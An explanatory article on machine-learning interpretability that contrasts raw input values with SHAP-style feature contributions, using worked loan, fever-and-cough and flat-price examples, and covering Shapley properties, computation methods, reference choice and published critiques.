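# Feature Attribution Explanations Compared with Raw Input Descriptions in Machine Learning

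## What a feature value says and what a contribution says

A machine learning model turns facts about a case into a prediction, such as a loan application into a risk score, a surgical patient's record into a probability of complications, or a flat's size and location into a price. People who use or are affected by these predictions often ask how the model arrived at a particular one. A *raw input description* lists what went into the model, such as an income of 40,000 and a debt ratio of 60%. A *feature attribution* gives each of those inputs a number for its part in the prediction. The two often appear on the same screen under the same row labels, so they are easy to confuse.

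*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reviewed 105 works and counted 56 that introduce a method for computing attributions. The best-known method is SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For very simple models, calculating the Shapley value takes one multiplication per feature, and an example with one loan applicant is enough to show what information a feature value and a contribution each contain.

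### One applicant, two accounts

Suppose a lender scores applicants for risk, where a higher score means more risk, with this formula:

risk score = 50 − 0.4 × income + 0.5 × debt ratio

The formula is the model. Its *features*, or input variables, are income in thousands, debt ratio in percent, and postcode, which the lender records but the formula gives no weight. A *feature value* is what a feature equals for a given applicant. Across the lender's applicants, the average income is 50 and the average debt ratio is 30, so the average score is 50 − 20 + 15 = 45.

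An applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 60 and the postcode 4127. Her score, the model's *prediction*, is 50 − 16 + 30 = 64.

The raw input description of her case is the list of those three feature values. A clerk could copy it from the application form without seeing the formula.

An attribution requires the formula, or at least a way to run it, and a *reference*, which is an input or set of cases to compare the prediction with. Here the reference is the lender's whole pool of applicants, and the attribution accounts for the gap between her 64 and their average of 45. Each feature gets a *contribution*, a signed number in the units of the model's output. For a linear model like this one, the contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between her value and the average value. Income contributes −0.4 × (40 − 50) = +4, and the debt ratio contributes 0.5 × (60 − 30)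 = +15. Postcode has a weight of zero, so it contributes nothing. The contributions add up to 19, which equals the gap.

| Feature | Feature value | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 thousand | 50 thousand | −0.4 | +4 |
| Debt ratio | 60% | 30% | +0.5 | +15 |
| Postcode | 4127 | none | 0 | 0 |
| All features | no meaningful total | | | +19 |

Lundberg and Lee give this formula for linear models, assuming that the features are independent of one another. They also require that a starting value plus all the contributions equal the prediction, a property they call *local accuracy*. Their corollary with the linear formula gives the model's intercept as the starting value, but elsewhere the paper defines it as the average prediction. In the loan example, the average prediction is 45, and 45 + 4 + 15 gives the correct prediction of 64. Starting from the intercept,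 50, would give 69.

### What differs between the two columns

An income of 40 is a fact about the applicant, which she could prove with a payslip. The +4 describes what the formula does with that income, so the only way to check it is to run the model.

Feature values also come in different units, such as thousands, percentages and codes, so adding 40 thousand to 60% makes no sense. Contributions are all in points of risk score, so a reader can rank them and add them up. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives the example of a 50-square-metre flat on the second floor, with a park nearby and a ban on cats. The model's prediction is €300,000, against an average of €310,000. The chapter's illustrative split puts all four features in euros, a common scale they wouldn't have without the model. The park contributes +€30,000, the area +€10,000, the floor €0 and the cat ban −€50,000,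 which add up to −€10,000, the difference between the prediction and the average.

An income of 40 does not count for or against the applicant until somebody decides how income relates to risk. Her income's contribution of +4 includes that direction, since the plus sign means that her income raises the score relative to the reference. The contribution is positive because the weight on income is negative and her income is below the average.

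A contribution also depends on the model and the reference, neither of which affects the feature value. If the lender refits the model and the weight on income becomes −0.2, her income contributes +2 instead of +4, though she still earns 40. If the lender keeps the original model but compares her with a poorer pool, with an average income of 30, her income contributes −0.4 × (40 − 30) = −4, so the sign changes even though her income and the formula stay the same. A contribution is therefore incomplete without its model and reference, unlike the statement "income: 40 thousand".

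### Two kinds of zero

The difference matters most when a contribution is zero. Another applicant has the same debt ratio as the first, 60, but an income of exactly 50. He scores 50 − 20 + 30 = 60. His debt ratio contributes +15, and his income and postcode each contribute 0.

The two zeros have different causes. A contribution in this model is a weight times a distance from the average, so it is zero when either factor is zero. The weight for postcode is zero, so the formula would return 60 for him wherever he lived. The formula uses everyone's income, but his equals the average, so the distance is zero. Sarpong and Commey list the two cases as separate axioms that attribution methods may satisfy. *Missingness* requires a zero for a feature whose value equals its reference value. The *dummy* axiom, with a close relative called *sensitivity-(b)*, requires a zero for a feature that does not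 affect the output. Many methods satisfy both axioms and therefore return 0 in both cases.

A reader who sees only a contribution of zero cannot tell whether the model does not use the feature or the feature's value is average. Knowing the value sometimes resolves this. If the first applicant's income had contributed zero, her value of 40 would show that the weight is zero, because she is 10 below the average. The second applicant's value of 50 is the average, so his contribution would be zero under any weight. To learn that the lender does use income, he needs the formula or the contribution of somebody who earns a different amount. Similarly, Molnar's flat is on the second floor, which contributes €0, and nobody can tell from that figure alone whether the pricing model does not use the floor or a second floor is typical.

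The second applicant would be wrong to conclude from his zero that the lender ignores income, because his score would go up by 8 points if he took a job that pays 30. Similarly, one applicant's zero contribution for postcode is weak evidence that a lender's model doesn't use postcodes. An auditor who wants to know should look at the formula, or check whether the contribution is zero for many applicants with different postcodes.

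An average income gets a contribution of zero here only because the model is linear. When the reference is a set of cases, a nonlinear model can give an average value a nonzero contribution. Suppose a model squares its single input and the reference cases are −1 and 1. The average input is 0 and the average output is 1, so an input of 0 gets a contribution of −1.

Models whose features interact can also produce a zero contribution that neither cause explains. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes/no features. When feature 1 is on, the output is 1, whatever feature 2 is. When feature 1 is off, the output is 1.5 with feature 2 on and −0.5 with it off. The input to explain has both features on. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Learning the value of feature 1 first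 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, a step of +0.25. Learning feature 2 first raises it to 1.25, and learning feature 1 then lowers it to 1, a step of −0.25. The Shapley value averages each feature's steps over the two orders, so feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2 gets +0.25, even though feature 1 alone guarantees the output and changing feature 2 would not alter it.

Létoffé and colleagues take this as proof that SHAP scores can mislead, and they propose computing Shapley values from a different value function (the rule that assigns an output when only some features are known). One can accept the example without going that far. The zero is a correct average of two steps that cancel, but it is a poor guide to whether the feature mattered, which is what most readers will want to know. The loan formula cannot produce a zero of this kind because its features do not interact, so their order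 makes no difference.

### Coefficients, averages, counterfactuals and dictionaries

Several other statements about a feature look enough like a contribution, or enough like a feature value, to cause trouble.

A *coefficient* is a feature's weight in the formula. For income it is −0.4 for every applicant. The *Shapley Values* chapter also distinguishes a feature's *effect*, which is the weight times the value, from its contribution, which is the effect minus the average effect. For the first applicant's income, the effect is −16 and the average effect is −20, so the contribution is +4. Any of these three numbers could arguably describe "what income did", although the coefficient and the effect are negative and the contribution is positive.

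*Global importance* describes a feature's role over a whole data set. Analysts often measure it by averaging the sizes of the contributions and ignoring their signs, because in a linear model the signed contributions average to exactly zero over the reference pool. For example, an applicant who earns 40 gets +4, and one who earns 60 gets −4. Another Shapley-based method, SAGE, measures how much of the model's predictive performance each feature accounts for, as Sarpong and Commey describe it. Unlike an attribution for one applicant, SAGE requires the true outcomes (who repaid and who defaulted). A feature can rank at the top of a global list and contribute nothing to an individual prediction, as income does for the man who earns 50.

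A *counterfactual* is a statement about an input that did not occur, such as "with an income of 50, the first applicant would have scored 60." The drop of 4 points matches her income's contribution only because the model is linear and the imagined income is the reference average. An income of 60 would have lowered her score by 8, but that drop cannot be calculated from the +4 contribution alone. The *Shapley Values* chapter gives the example of a claim that earning €300 more a year would raise a borrower's credit score by five points, which Shapley values cannot support.

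A *data dictionary* entry explains what a column means and does not describe any applicant. For a widely used set of German credit records, the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists a feature named "Attribute1" and defines it as the status of the applicant's existing checking account. A code list at the University of Iowa gives the values' meanings: A11 is a balance below zero Deutschmarks, A14 is no checking account, and A34, under credit history, is a critical account or other credits at another bank. "Attribute1 = A11" is an accurate raw input description, but readers need the dictionary to understand it.

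### Raw features are often not raw

A lookup solves the problem in that last example, but in many systems the values that reach the model have already gone through several rounds of processing. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, for example, also holds a second version of the credit data for algorithms that cannot handle categories. An editor added indicator variables to this version and converted some ordered categories to integers, so a model trained on it receives numbers in place of phrases from the application form.

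Rescaling does the same to quantities. Suppose incomes in the loan example have a standard deviation of 20, and the lender standardises them by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The first applicant's income is now −0.5. The weight on income becomes −8, and the contribution is −8 × −0.5 = +4, as before. Standardising leaves the attribution unchanged but makes the description hard to read, so here, unusually, the contribution is easier to understand than the feature value. A display can fix this by converting the −0.5 back to 40 thousand.

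Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that models are "only as interpretable as their features". They distinguish features that are ready for the model from features that people can use. Their examples of unreadable features include columns named "x12" and "M_miss_DOB" (mother's date of birth missing). Their evidence is mostly experience from five applied projects, so it shows what goes wrong better than it shows how often.

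One of those projects gave child welfare screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, from a linear model with over 400 features, along with each feature's contribution. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation, although people had chosen the features by hand and worded them in ordinary English. A typical row read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Clearer rows could also be baffling. One expert saw that two parents with missing dates of birth significantly lowered the risk, and could not imagine why that would be protective. The expert understood both the feature value and the contribution, but neither column gives a reason for the model to connect them.

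Sometimes the original data is more useful than the features computed from it. Security analysts in another of the projects got more from the original network logs than from summary features, because they had to look at the specific domains a suspect machine had contacted. Clinicians had similar trouble with averages of vital signs and found the original signals easier to interpret.

Filled-in values are harder to spot. Many models cannot accept a blank, so developers replace it with an estimate, often the average. When Zytek and colleagues worked with satellite data, their charts at first showed real and filled-in readings the same way, which confused users. In the loan example, an applicant who leaves the income box empty would be entered with an income of 50 and get a contribution of 0. Unless the lender flags the value as an estimate, her row would show the same value and contribution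 as that of an applicant who really earns 50.

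## How Shapley values turn a prediction into contributions

Unlike the features in the loan formula, the features in most models that need explaining interact. For example, a model might give a disease risk of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. The model does not determine how much of the 80 belongs to the fever, because neither symptom produces any risk without the other. Dividing the risk between them requires a rule, and SHAP uses the Shapley value.

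### From shared payoffs to predictions

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 for games in which players earn money by forming groups, or *coalitions*. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes a player's value as an evaluation, made in advance, of the player's prospects in the game. If a factory owner and a worker can earn 100 together and nothing alone, each has a Shapley value of 50. Shapley defined the values through conditions that a division of the earnings should satisfy. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists three, and only one formula satisfies them all.

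Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) applied the rule to single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. An online textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, credits them with the idea. They treat the feature values of one case as the players, and the difference between the model's prediction for that case and its average prediction as the payoff.

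Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to correct a fault in earlier methods, which hid one feature at a time and measured the change in the prediction. Suppose a model returns 1 if at least one of two binary inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. Hiding either input leaves the output at 1, so neither appears to contribute anything. Yet the average output over the four possible input combinations is 3/4, so the rise to 1 is left unexplained. They instead considered every subset of features, giving each feature the effect it has alone plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. In this example, each input alone raises the expected output by 1/4, and the two together also raise it by only 1/4, so their interaction is −1/4. Each input therefore gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. They proved that this procedure always gives the Shapley value.

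Lundberg and Lee's first version of SHAP, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), extended Štrumbelj's method. In their 2017 paper, they pointed out that six existing methods explain a prediction in the same form, as a starting value plus one number for each feature. They then proved that, within that form, only Shapley values satisfy a short list of desirable properties.

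### The formula

For a model with d features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i.

A coalition S is a set of features whose values are known, and |S| is the number of features in it. The value function v gives the model's expected output when only those values are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in expected output when the value of feature i also becomes known.

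The first bracket is a weight. It is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are revealed one at a time in random order. An exclamation mark denotes a factorial, the number of possible orders of a set of things, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1. The features in S can be ordered in |S|! ways before i, and the rest in (d − |S| − 1)! ways after it, so the weight is the product of these two numbers divided by d!, the number of orders of all d features. Adding up the weighted changes gives the average change that i makes over all orders.

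### Fever and cough

The fever-and-cough model comes from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018). All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is (80 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 20. A patient with both symptoms has a risk of 80, and the contributions have to add up to the 60-point difference.

Suppose a doctor learns about the symptoms one at a time. If she knows only that the patient has a fever, the patient is equally likely to have a cough (risk 80) or not (risk 0), so the expected risk is 40. It is also 40 if she knows only that the patient has a cough. Marginal and conditional value functions fill in unknown features differently, but they give the same numbers here because the two symptoms are independent.

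| What the doctor knows | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Fever only | 40 |
| Cough only | 40 |
| Fever and cough | 80 |

Learning about the fever first raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, a step of 20. Learning about it after the cough raises the risk from 40 to 80, a step of 40. The formula gives each step a weight of 1/2, because 0! × 1! / 2! and 1! × 0! / 2! both equal 1/2. Fever therefore contributes (20 + 40) / 2 = 30. The calculation for cough is identical, so the two contributions add up to 60, the full rise in risk from 20 to 80.

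Another patient has a fever but no cough, so her risk is 0, which is 20 below average. Learning about her fever first still raises the expected risk by 20. Learning about it second changes nothing, because the absence of a cough has already brought the risk to 0. Her fever contributes (20 + 0) / 2 = +10, and the absence of a cough contributes (−20 − 40) / 2 = −30. Both patients have a fever, but it contributes 30 for the first and 10 for the second. This can't happen with the loan formula, where an income of 40 contributes +4 for every applicant.

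Lundberg and colleagues tested whether people would choose to split the points 30 and 30. They recruited 34 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, without selecting for machine learning expertise. They showed the participants the model as a decision tree, told them that a fever and a cough had raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The equal split was the most popular answer. Fewer people gave more to fever, which is at the top of the tree, and fewer still gave more to cough.

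This is weak evidence for Shapley values. The two symptoms have identical roles, so anyone who splits things evenly when in doubt will give the Shapley answer. People also had to divide a total, so their answers can't show whether they would explain the risk that way unprompted. Some might prefer to attribute the risk to the combination of symptoms.

An example with unequal roles is a better test, and Lundberg and Lee had already tried one with 52 people. In it, three men share a prize of $1 for each question that the highest scorer answers correctly. They answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they win $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men split the $4 that either could have won alone, and the first man gets the last dollar, which only he could add. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods they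 compared. However, they present only the most common answer, so it is unclear how much people disagreed. Neither test measured whether the numbers helped anybody understand or use a model.

### Four properties and what they mean for a reader

The Shapley value is the only division that has all four of the following properties.

*Efficiency* is the game-theory name for local accuracy, which means that the contributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average. Because of this, a reader can say that fever accounts for half of the first patient's 60-point rise. But a correct total doesn't show that the individual contributions are right, since giving 59 points to fever and 1 to cough would also add up to 60.

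*Symmetry* means that two features get the same contribution if they make the same difference to every coalition. Two such features therefore can't get different contributions merely because of how the model is arranged. An older method for decision trees, which Lundberg and colleagues call the Saabas method, lacks this property. It follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature at that split. With fever at the top of the tree, fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. Putting cough at the top instead would reverse these numbers, even though the tree's predictions would be identical.

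The *dummy* property gives zero to a feature that makes no difference to any coalition, like postcode in the loan example. A feature with a nonzero contribution must make a difference to some coalition, but it may still be unnecessary for a particular prediction. The patient with a fever and no cough would have a risk of 0 with or without the fever, yet her fever contributes +10. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls such a feature *irrelevant* because it does not occur in any irreducible rule that guarantees the prediction. Here the only such rule is "no cough, therefore 0". The paper proves that, in yes/no models with any number of features, an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also proves that a relevant feature can get exactly zero, as feature 1 does in the earlier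 example from Létoffé and colleagues. These results are a good reason not to use Shapley values to find out which facts guaranteed a prediction.

*Additivity* means that if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two models. Lundberg and colleagues describe a second model that adds 10 points of risk for anyone with a cough. Half of all patients have a cough, so the extra term averages 5 and contributes 10 − 5 = +5 for a patient who has one. For the patient with both symptoms, cough therefore contributes 30 + 5 = 35, and fever still contributes 30. For the same reason, a lender who averages the scores of several models can also average their contributions, provided the reference stays the same.

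Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a different list of conditions, building on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young. One is *consistency*: if a model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before in every coalition, its contribution must not fall. This matters when comparing explanations before and after a model update. The Saabas method fails this condition too. The second model's tree has cough at the top, so cough's contribution drops from 40 to 25, even though it now has a larger effect on the risk.

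### The case against taking the properties for granted

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that a good way to divide a game's proceeds isn't automatically a good measure of feature importance. On this view, the uniqueness proof doesn't by itself make SHAP the one correct explanation. They question additivity in particular, because the sum of two games is not an especially meaningful idea. They quote a game theory textbook that calls this axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and the dummy property.

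Without additivity, the remaining properties allow very different answers. For example, Kumar and colleagues describe an alternative that divides the total equally among all features that make any difference. For the first loan applicant, income and debt ratio would contribute +9.5 each instead of +4 and +15. That would explain the loan formula poorly, and Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary to get meaningful numbers from a linear model.

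They object that Shapley values give equally uninformative answers for some nonlinear models. Suppose a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with averages of zero. The expected output stays at zero until the last feature is known, so whichever feature comes last gets the whole output, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share. With two features valued at 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each feature contributes 5. Yet raising the first feature by one would double the output to 20, while raising the second by one would increase it only to 11.

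Equal shares are reasonable if the reader wants to know how much of the output depends on knowing each feature, because the expected output is zero when either one is unknown. But they don't show which feature has more leverage, which is what many people would take "importance" to mean.

Kumar and colleagues also question the averaging. Each step in an order compares predictions with and without one feature, such as fever when the doctor already knows about the cough. People usually care about some of these comparisons more than others. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, beetles grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. Asked why a beetle with both mutations has long wings, people prefer to cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference incompatible with splitting the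 outcome among all three causes.

If long wings count as 1, and the reference is a beetle with neither the temperature nor the mutations, the temperature gets a Shapley value of 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. The conflict is therefore milder than it sounds, because the largest value goes to the cause people would name. The mutations still get a share, which an ordinary explanation would leave out.

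The proof is also limited in a more basic way, because it applies only after somebody has chosen a value function. Different value functions can produce different contributions for the same prediction, and each set of contributions will have all four properties. The properties are a strong reason to prefer Shapley values to the Saabas method, but they do not show that 30 is the fever's true share of the risk.

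### Avoiding 2 to the power d coalitions

A model with d features has 2^d coalitions, because each feature can be either in or out. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, and 30 give more than a billion. The exact Shapley formula requires an expected output for each coalition, which usually means running the model many times and averaging the results.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used random sampling to avoid this. To estimate one feature's contribution, their algorithm picks a random order of the features and a random other case. It builds two versions of that case that differ only in the feature of interest, runs the model on both and records the difference. The average of many differences approaches the Shapley value. For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, they calculated that about 65,000 samples per feature would be enough in the worst case to put 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of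 the exact value. In their experiments, about a thousand samples gave a reasonably small error. But the algorithm repeats the work for each feature, and an explanation for one model with 279 features took more than an hour on an ordinary laptop of the time.

*KernelSHAP*, Lundberg and Lee's method for any type of model, estimates all the contributions together with a weighted linear regression. Each row of data in the regression is a coalition, with a 1 for every known feature and a 0 for every unknown one, and the outcome is the expected output for that coalition. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values if a coalition of size s has the weight

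(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. With ten features, for example, a coalition of one counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the fit to start at the average and end at the prediction.

In the fever example, the intercept must be 20 and the two coefficients must sum to 60. The two remaining coalitions, fever alone and cough alone, each have an expected risk of 40, which is 20 above the intercept. The regression therefore sets both coefficients as close to 20 as possible while keeping their sum at 60, which gives 30 each.

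The regression saves time only when it uses a sample of the coalitions, because fitting it to every coalition would still require evaluating all 2^d of them. Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used three out of 100, and found that it needed fewer model runs than the earlier sampling method to reach similar accuracy. When KernelSHAP samples, its results are estimates. The regression forces the contributions to add up to the correct total even if the individual numbers are off, so a correct total doesn't show that they are accurate.

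*TreeSHAP*, from Lundberg and colleagues' 2018 paper, works only for decision trees and models that add up many trees, but it has no sampling error. The expected output for a coalition is easy to compute in a tree. At a split on a known feature, the algorithm follows the patient's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases in each. If the cough is known and the fever is not, half the weight goes to the branch without fever, where the risk is 0, and half to the branch with fever and cough, where the risk is 80. The expected risk is 40, as before.

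Repeating this for every coalition would still take too long. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once, tracking the proportion of coalitions that would reach each leaf. It does this separately for each coalition size, because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on size. It then adds up the results across trees, which additivity allows. The computing time grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of 2 to the power d. For trees of depth 10 and a model with 100 features, this replaces a factor of about 10 to the power 30 with one of 100. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction from a model with 1,000 such trees took 0.08 seconds. The Python library shap, which *midr* (2025) describes as the most widely recognised implementation of SHAP, offers both KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP.

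### Other ways to get a number for each feature

The simplest alternative is to remove one feature at a time, as in the methods that Štrumbelj and Kononenko criticised. Hiding the first patient's fever lowers the expected risk from 80 to 40, so fever gets 40, and cough gets 40 for the same reason. These add up to 80, although the patient's risk is only 60 above average. Each figure is correct for hiding that symptom alone, but both include the effect of the combination, so adding them counts that effect twice. In the example with two inputs where either is enough, removal undercounts instead, giving both inputs zero.

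LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes altered versions of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text or blurring patches of an image. It runs the model on these versions and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. KernelSHAP is also a regression of this form, but LIME's developers chose LIME's weights by rule of thumb, so its contributions need not add up to the prediction. In the fever example, a regression that gave the four coalitions equal weight would start at 15 and add 30 for each symptom, for a total of 75 instead of 80.

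Integrated Gradients is for models with smooth outputs, such as neural networks. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the method moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and adds up each feature's effect along the way. The contributions sum to the difference between the two outputs. The method can't explain the fever tree, whose output jumps from 0 to 80, but it works on the smooth formula 80 × fever × cough, where each symptom can take any value from 0 to 1. On the line from no symptoms to both, the slope for fever is 80 times the current value of cough, so it averages 40. The same is true for cough, so each symptom gets 40. The total is correctly 80 because the baseline here is a patient with no symptoms and a risk of 0, instead of the average patient. A Shapley calculation with the same baseline would also give 40 and 40.

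## What a contribution is measured against

The first loan applicant's income contributed +4 because the lender compared her with its whole pool of applicants. Suppose a loan officer compares her only with approved applicants, whose average income is 60 and average debt ratio is 20. Their average score is 50 − 24 + 10 = 36. Her score is still 64, so the gap between her score and the average grows from 19 to 28. Her income now contributes −0.4 × (40 − 60) = +8, and her debt ratio contributes 0.5 × (60 − 20) = +20.

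Both attributions are correct. One explains why she scores higher than a typical applicant, and the other why she scores higher than the people who got loans. If the lender rejected her, she will probably find the comparison with approved applicants more useful.

Sarpong and Commey list other common references, including an input of all zeros, the population average, a sample of the training data, and a blurred copy of an image. An all-zero reference can give strange results for tabular data. An imaginary applicant with no income and no debt would score 50. Compared with that person, the first applicant's income contributes −16, so it appears to count in her favour.

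| Reference | Reference score | Income | Debt ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45 | +4 | +15 | +19 |
| Approved applicants | 36 | +8 | +20 | +28 |
| No income and no debt | 50 | −16 | +30 | +14 |

### Three ways to fill in an unknown feature

Choosing the reference cases still leaves a decision about how to use them. A model can't run with some of its inputs missing, so the value function has to determine what replaces them. Sarpong and Commey describe three versions, where x is the case to explain, S is the set of known features and S̄ is the set of unknown ones:

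- **Fixed reference:** v(S) = f(x_S, r_S̄). The unknown features take their values from a single reference input, r.
- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) ]. The unknown features take their values from each reference case in turn, and v is the average output.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. The average covers only cases that have the same known values as x.

Suppose only the applicant's income of 40 is known. With the average applicant as a fixed reference, her debt ratio is set to the average of 30, and the expected score is 50 − 16 + 15 = 49. The marginal version combines her income with every applicant's debt ratio and averages the scores, which also gives 49 because the model is linear.

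The conditional version averages the score over only the applicants who earn 40. If people with low incomes tend to have more debt, these applicants might have an average debt ratio of 40, which gives an expected score of 54. Suppose also that applicants with a debt ratio of 60 earn 45 on average, so knowing only her debt ratio gives an expected score of 50 − 18 + 30 = 62. Learning her income first then raises the expected score from 45 to 54, and learning it second raises it from 62 to 64. Her income contributes (9 + 2) / 2 = +5.5 instead of +4, and her debt ratio contributes +13.5 instead of +15. The total is still 19.

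The marginal and conditional versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. Income and debt usually aren't independent, and neither are most features in a typical table.

### A feature and its copy

The difference is easiest to see when one feature duplicates another. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe a model with two binary features that are always equal, both 0 in half of all cases and both 1 in the other half. The model returns the value of the first feature and does not use the second. In the case being explained, both features are 1, so the output is 1, compared with an average output of 0.5.

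| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when the second feature alone is known. The marginal version keeps the second feature at 1 and draws the first from all cases, so the expected output stays at 0.5. The conditional version uses only cases where the second feature is 1. The first feature is also 1 in all of them, so the expected output is 1.

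With the marginal version, the first feature contributes 0.5 and the second contributes 0. With the conditional version, whichever feature is added first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each contributes 0.25 when averaged over the two orders.

This nonzero contribution seems to violate the dummy property, which requires that a feature that makes no difference receive a contribution of zero. Janzing and colleagues point out that the property applies to the value function, not directly to the model. Learning the second feature's value changes the conditional expectation, even though changing that input would never change the model's output. A nonzero conditional contribution therefore doesn't prove that a model uses a feature.

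### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is correct. They distinguish facts about a person from the numbers that enter the model. An analyst can change one of those numbers and leave the others alone, even if the corresponding facts always occur together. The marginal value function measures the average output after such a change. The analyst can calculate this average without knowing how the facts influence one another.

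Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. They approximated it with the marginal version, which was easier to compute, by assuming that the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version was the right quantity to begin with, and that attempts to estimate the conditional version more accurately are misguided.

Their experiments are less persuasive than their argument. They explained linear models of simulated data and of smartphone sensor readings, and found larger errors with the conditional version. But they defined the correct contribution as a feature's weight times its difference from the average, which is what the marginal version computes for a linear model. The experiments therefore show how much the two versions can differ, but not which one people should prefer.

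The marginal version also has a drawback, because it runs the model on combinations of feature values that may be impossible. In the example with the copied feature, it includes inputs where one feature is 1 and the other is 0. Suppose a second model matches the original except that it returns 4 when the first feature is 1 and the second is 0. The two models give the same output for every case that can occur, but the marginal contributions are 0.5 and 0 for the original and 1.25 and −0.75 for the second model. The conditional contributions are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models.

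Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions should depend on the purpose of the explanation. They describe the marginal version as "true to the model" and the conditional version as "true to the data", so each can be right for a different question. Kumar and colleagues had presented the conflict between the two as a fundamental problem for Shapley explanations.

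"True to the Model or True to the Data?" uses loan decisions as its example of being true to the model. Its logistic regression, trained on data from the peer-to-peer lending site LendingClub, predicts which borrowers will default. For each applicant, the features were ranked by contribution, and up to ten were then set to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because a feature's marginal contribution in a linear model is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. The test still shows why a lender explaining its own model should prefer the marginal version.

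Chen and colleagues illustrate being true to the data with an example from cancer research. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a Lasso model, a type of regression that tends to select a few features from each correlated group and discard the rest. Ranking the genes by their conditional contributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by their marginal contributions. A biologist looking for genes to test would not want to miss one because the model used a correlated gene instead.

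However, Chen and colleagues got similar results for those genes by using marginal contributions from an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities for the conditional version took six hours on a laptop. Conditional averages are hard to estimate because few cases, if any, share the same combination of values, so analysts usually need assumptions about how the features vary together.

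Chen and colleagues also show an unused feature receiving credit in real data. They used health survey records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, so its marginal contribution was zero, but its conditional contribution was nonzero because it is correlated with features the model used. The same effect could help an auditor detect whether a lender's model relies on substitutes for a feature it officially excludes, such as race. But the auditor could also check directly how the excluded feature correlates with the model's inputs, and a conditional contribution does not prove that the excluded feature entered the model.

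Some variants add information about which features cause others. One is causal Shapley values, by Heskes and colleagues (2020), cited in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024). If low income leads people to borrow more, a causal method can credit income with some of the effect of the debt. The preprint *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring feature importance requires causal context. These methods require assumptions about cause and effect that the marginal version avoids.

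### When an irrelevant feature gets all the credit

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their colleagues think that all of these value functions can mislead. By their standard, a feature is *relevant* only if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. The fever of the patient without a cough failed this standard. For numerical outputs, the guarantee can allow the prediction to change within a chosen tolerance.

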